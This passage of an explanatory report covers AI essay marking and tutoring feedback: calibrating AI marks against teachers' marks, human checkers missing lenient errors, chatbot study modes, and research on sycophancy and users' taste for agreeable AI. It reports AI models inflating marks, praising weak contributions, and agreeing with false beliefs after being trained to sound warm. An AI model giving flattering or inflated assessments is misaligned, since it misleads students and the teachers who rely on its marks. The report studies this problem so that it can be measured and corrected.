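adjusted mark = 60 + (AI mark − 66) ÷ 0.25

This makes the marks much worse. The AI gave essays 2 and 3 the same mark, so any formula that uses only the AI's marks will keep them equal. The AI also placed the worst essay above both of them, and stretching turns that 5-point mistake into a 20-point one. A gentler stretch, just enough to match the spread of the teacher's marks, gives an average error of 11.8, which is still worse than subtracting 6.

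The same thing happened with real assignments. Corsi and colleagues estimated the corrections from 153 human-marked assignments, a fifth of the total, and applied them to the rest. Stretching Claude's marks made them less accurate than a constant adjustment alone, but it raised weighted kappa from 0.46 to 0.49, because kappa is higher when marks have a realistic spread. A university that checked only kappa would conclude that stretching had worked, even though it had moved the typical student's mark further from the human one.

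The size of the sample affects how precisely teachers can estimate the AI's mean bias. At Manchester Metropolitan, the gap between Claude's mark and the human mark had a standard deviation of about 10 points across assignments. With that much variation, 25 assignments would give the mean bias to within about 4 points, and 100 to within about 2. Teachers should mark the sample without seeing the AI's marks, which might influence them. They also need to repeat the comparison whenever the model changes, as Corsi and colleagues recommend.

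The correction makes the AI's marks match those of the people who marked the sample, so if they are lenient, the adjusted marks will be too. It also doesn't change the comments, which Zhao and colleagues found can stay warm even when the marks are strict.

### Having people check the AI

Lenient mistakes are harder for a human checker to catch than strict ones. In the Michigan essay trial, Lu and colleagues found that teaching assistants could easily correct the AI when it wrongly reported that an essay had failed to meet a requirement, but found it harder to notice when it wrongly reported that the essay had met one. Presumably the assistants reread the essay when the AI reports a problem, but see no reason to when it reports none. Lu and colleagues suggest making the AI stricter than the standard requires, since people can correct errors of that kind.

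Checking also takes up much of the time that AI marking was meant to save. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* describes work by Kortemeyer and colleagues on a calculus exam at ETH Zürich, in which GPT-5's marks explained 85% of the variation in the human marks. Keeping only the marks that met a cautious confidence threshold raised that figure to 95%, but left about 70% of the items for people to mark.

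### Tutoring modes and critical instructions

A student at home has no calibrated sample and no teaching assistant, so stricter feedback has to come from the model itself. Several companies now offer learning modes. According to OpenAI's *Introducing study mode*, the company launched ChatGPT's version by adding instructions to the ordinary model, which let it change the mode quickly but led to some inconsistent behaviour. OpenAI planned to train study mode's behaviour into its main models later.

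There is very little evidence on whether chatbots' learning modes give less lenient feedback. *TeachLM* (2025) reports informal tests of the modes from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. None of the three modes spent much time finding out what the student already knew, and OpenAI's still gave away answers with little prompting. The tests did not measure how much the modes praised students' work or how often they missed faults in it.

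ChatGPT's study mode praised one reviewer and corrected another. In *First Impressions of ChatGPT's Study Mode*, Furze (2025) played a bored literature student, asked what the point of it all was, and was praised for asking the kind of deep question that strong students ask. In Edutopia's *Putting ChatGPT's Study Mode Through Its Paces*, the reviewer deliberately wrote 0.000084 as 8.4 × 10⁻⁷, and the chatbot caught the mistake and explained how to fix it. A tutor could easily do both, and catching a wrong exponent is little evidence of how it would judge a weak essay, which has no single correct answer to check against.

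Kasneci and Kasneci tested ordinary models acting as tutors, not these dedicated modes. They argue that developers should treat each kind of pressure separately, because a tutor that gives in to misplaced jargon must learn to keep to the level of the lesson, while one that gives in to pleas must learn to be kind without backing down.

Instructions to be less agreeable mostly concern the user's claims. Of the two prompts in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), one tells the model to consider whether a claim is correct before agreeing, and the other tells it to treat claims as hypotheses and not to change its answer merely because the user objects. But a student who pastes in an essay and asks for comments has made no claim about its quality for the model to dispute. An instruction to prevent inflated feedback would have to cover the model's own assessment, for example by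 asking for the most serious weakness first.

Training a model to sound warm may make lenient feedback harder to correct. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026) reports that models trained to sound friendlier became more likely to agree with false beliefs, such as the idea that coughing can stop a heart attack. A company that trains an AI tutor to be encouraging could therefore unintentionally make it less accurate. The finding does not cover marking, but it is a reason to test a model for missed faults after changing its tone.

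### Correcting too far

It is easier to make a model stricter than to make it more accurate. When Corsi and colleagues told their models to stop bunching marks in the middle of the scale, Claude and GPT-5.4 gave even lower marks, although their marks had already been too low. Sapkota and Murshed's strict baseline prompt also made models too harsh.

In an earlier study by Kortemeyer and colleagues, also described in *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, GPT-4 marked 252 thermodynamics exams. About 95% of the students it marked as passing had actually passed, but it identified only about half of all the students who had passed. An examiner can correct this by rechecking every fail, but someone using a chatbot alone has no such check and may throw away a sound argument because the chatbot criticised it.

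Tests of sycophancy can miss feedback that is too critical. Every student in Kasneci and Kasneci's benchmark holds a misconception, so a tutor that contradicted everyone would get a perfect score. A fairer test would also include students who state correct answers under the same pressure. For the same reason, tests of praise need good work as well as bad. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) includes a five-point scale for rating whether praise is out of proportion to what the user contributed, which is better than counting compliments. But GPT-5.4 applied the scale in that test, and a model that overrates the work will also rate inflated praise as proportionate.

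### Whether users will accept criticism

Companies have less reason to fix leniency if their customers enjoy it. Naveed and Fain found that people were less satisfied with an objective assistant than with the ordinary version of the same model. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people could choose between an AI that agreed with them, a neutral one and one that challenged them, and 54.6% chose the agreeable one. That is well above the one-third expected by chance, but nearly half chose one of the other two.

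*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 people, is more encouraging. Participants did not prefer more sycophantic versions of the AI. Although the ordinary model was measurably sycophantic, talking to it made people's decisions more accurate where there was a right answer, and less extreme on average. Making the model more sycophantic weakened this moderating effect. The information in a reply can evidently outweigh the flattery, at least when the model has something useful to add.

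People may also mind criticism less when they can use it. *The Missing Evaluation Axis* (2026) examined 10,000 pieces of student work and the AI feedback on them. Students were more likely to rate feedback as very helpful if it guided them to the next step, and less likely if it only identified their mistake. They also preferred a tutor designed around misconceptions to an earlier version, though different students used the two in different semesters.

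All the feedback in that study had an acceptable tone, so the study can't show how blunt a tutor can be before students stop listening. *The Future of Feedback* (2026), which reports discussions among researchers, lists how to keep students engaged with critical feedback as an open question. Its participants also noted that students may judge feedback by how credible its source seems rather than by its quality. A developer who relies on student ratings could therefore make a tutor too critical or too lenient.
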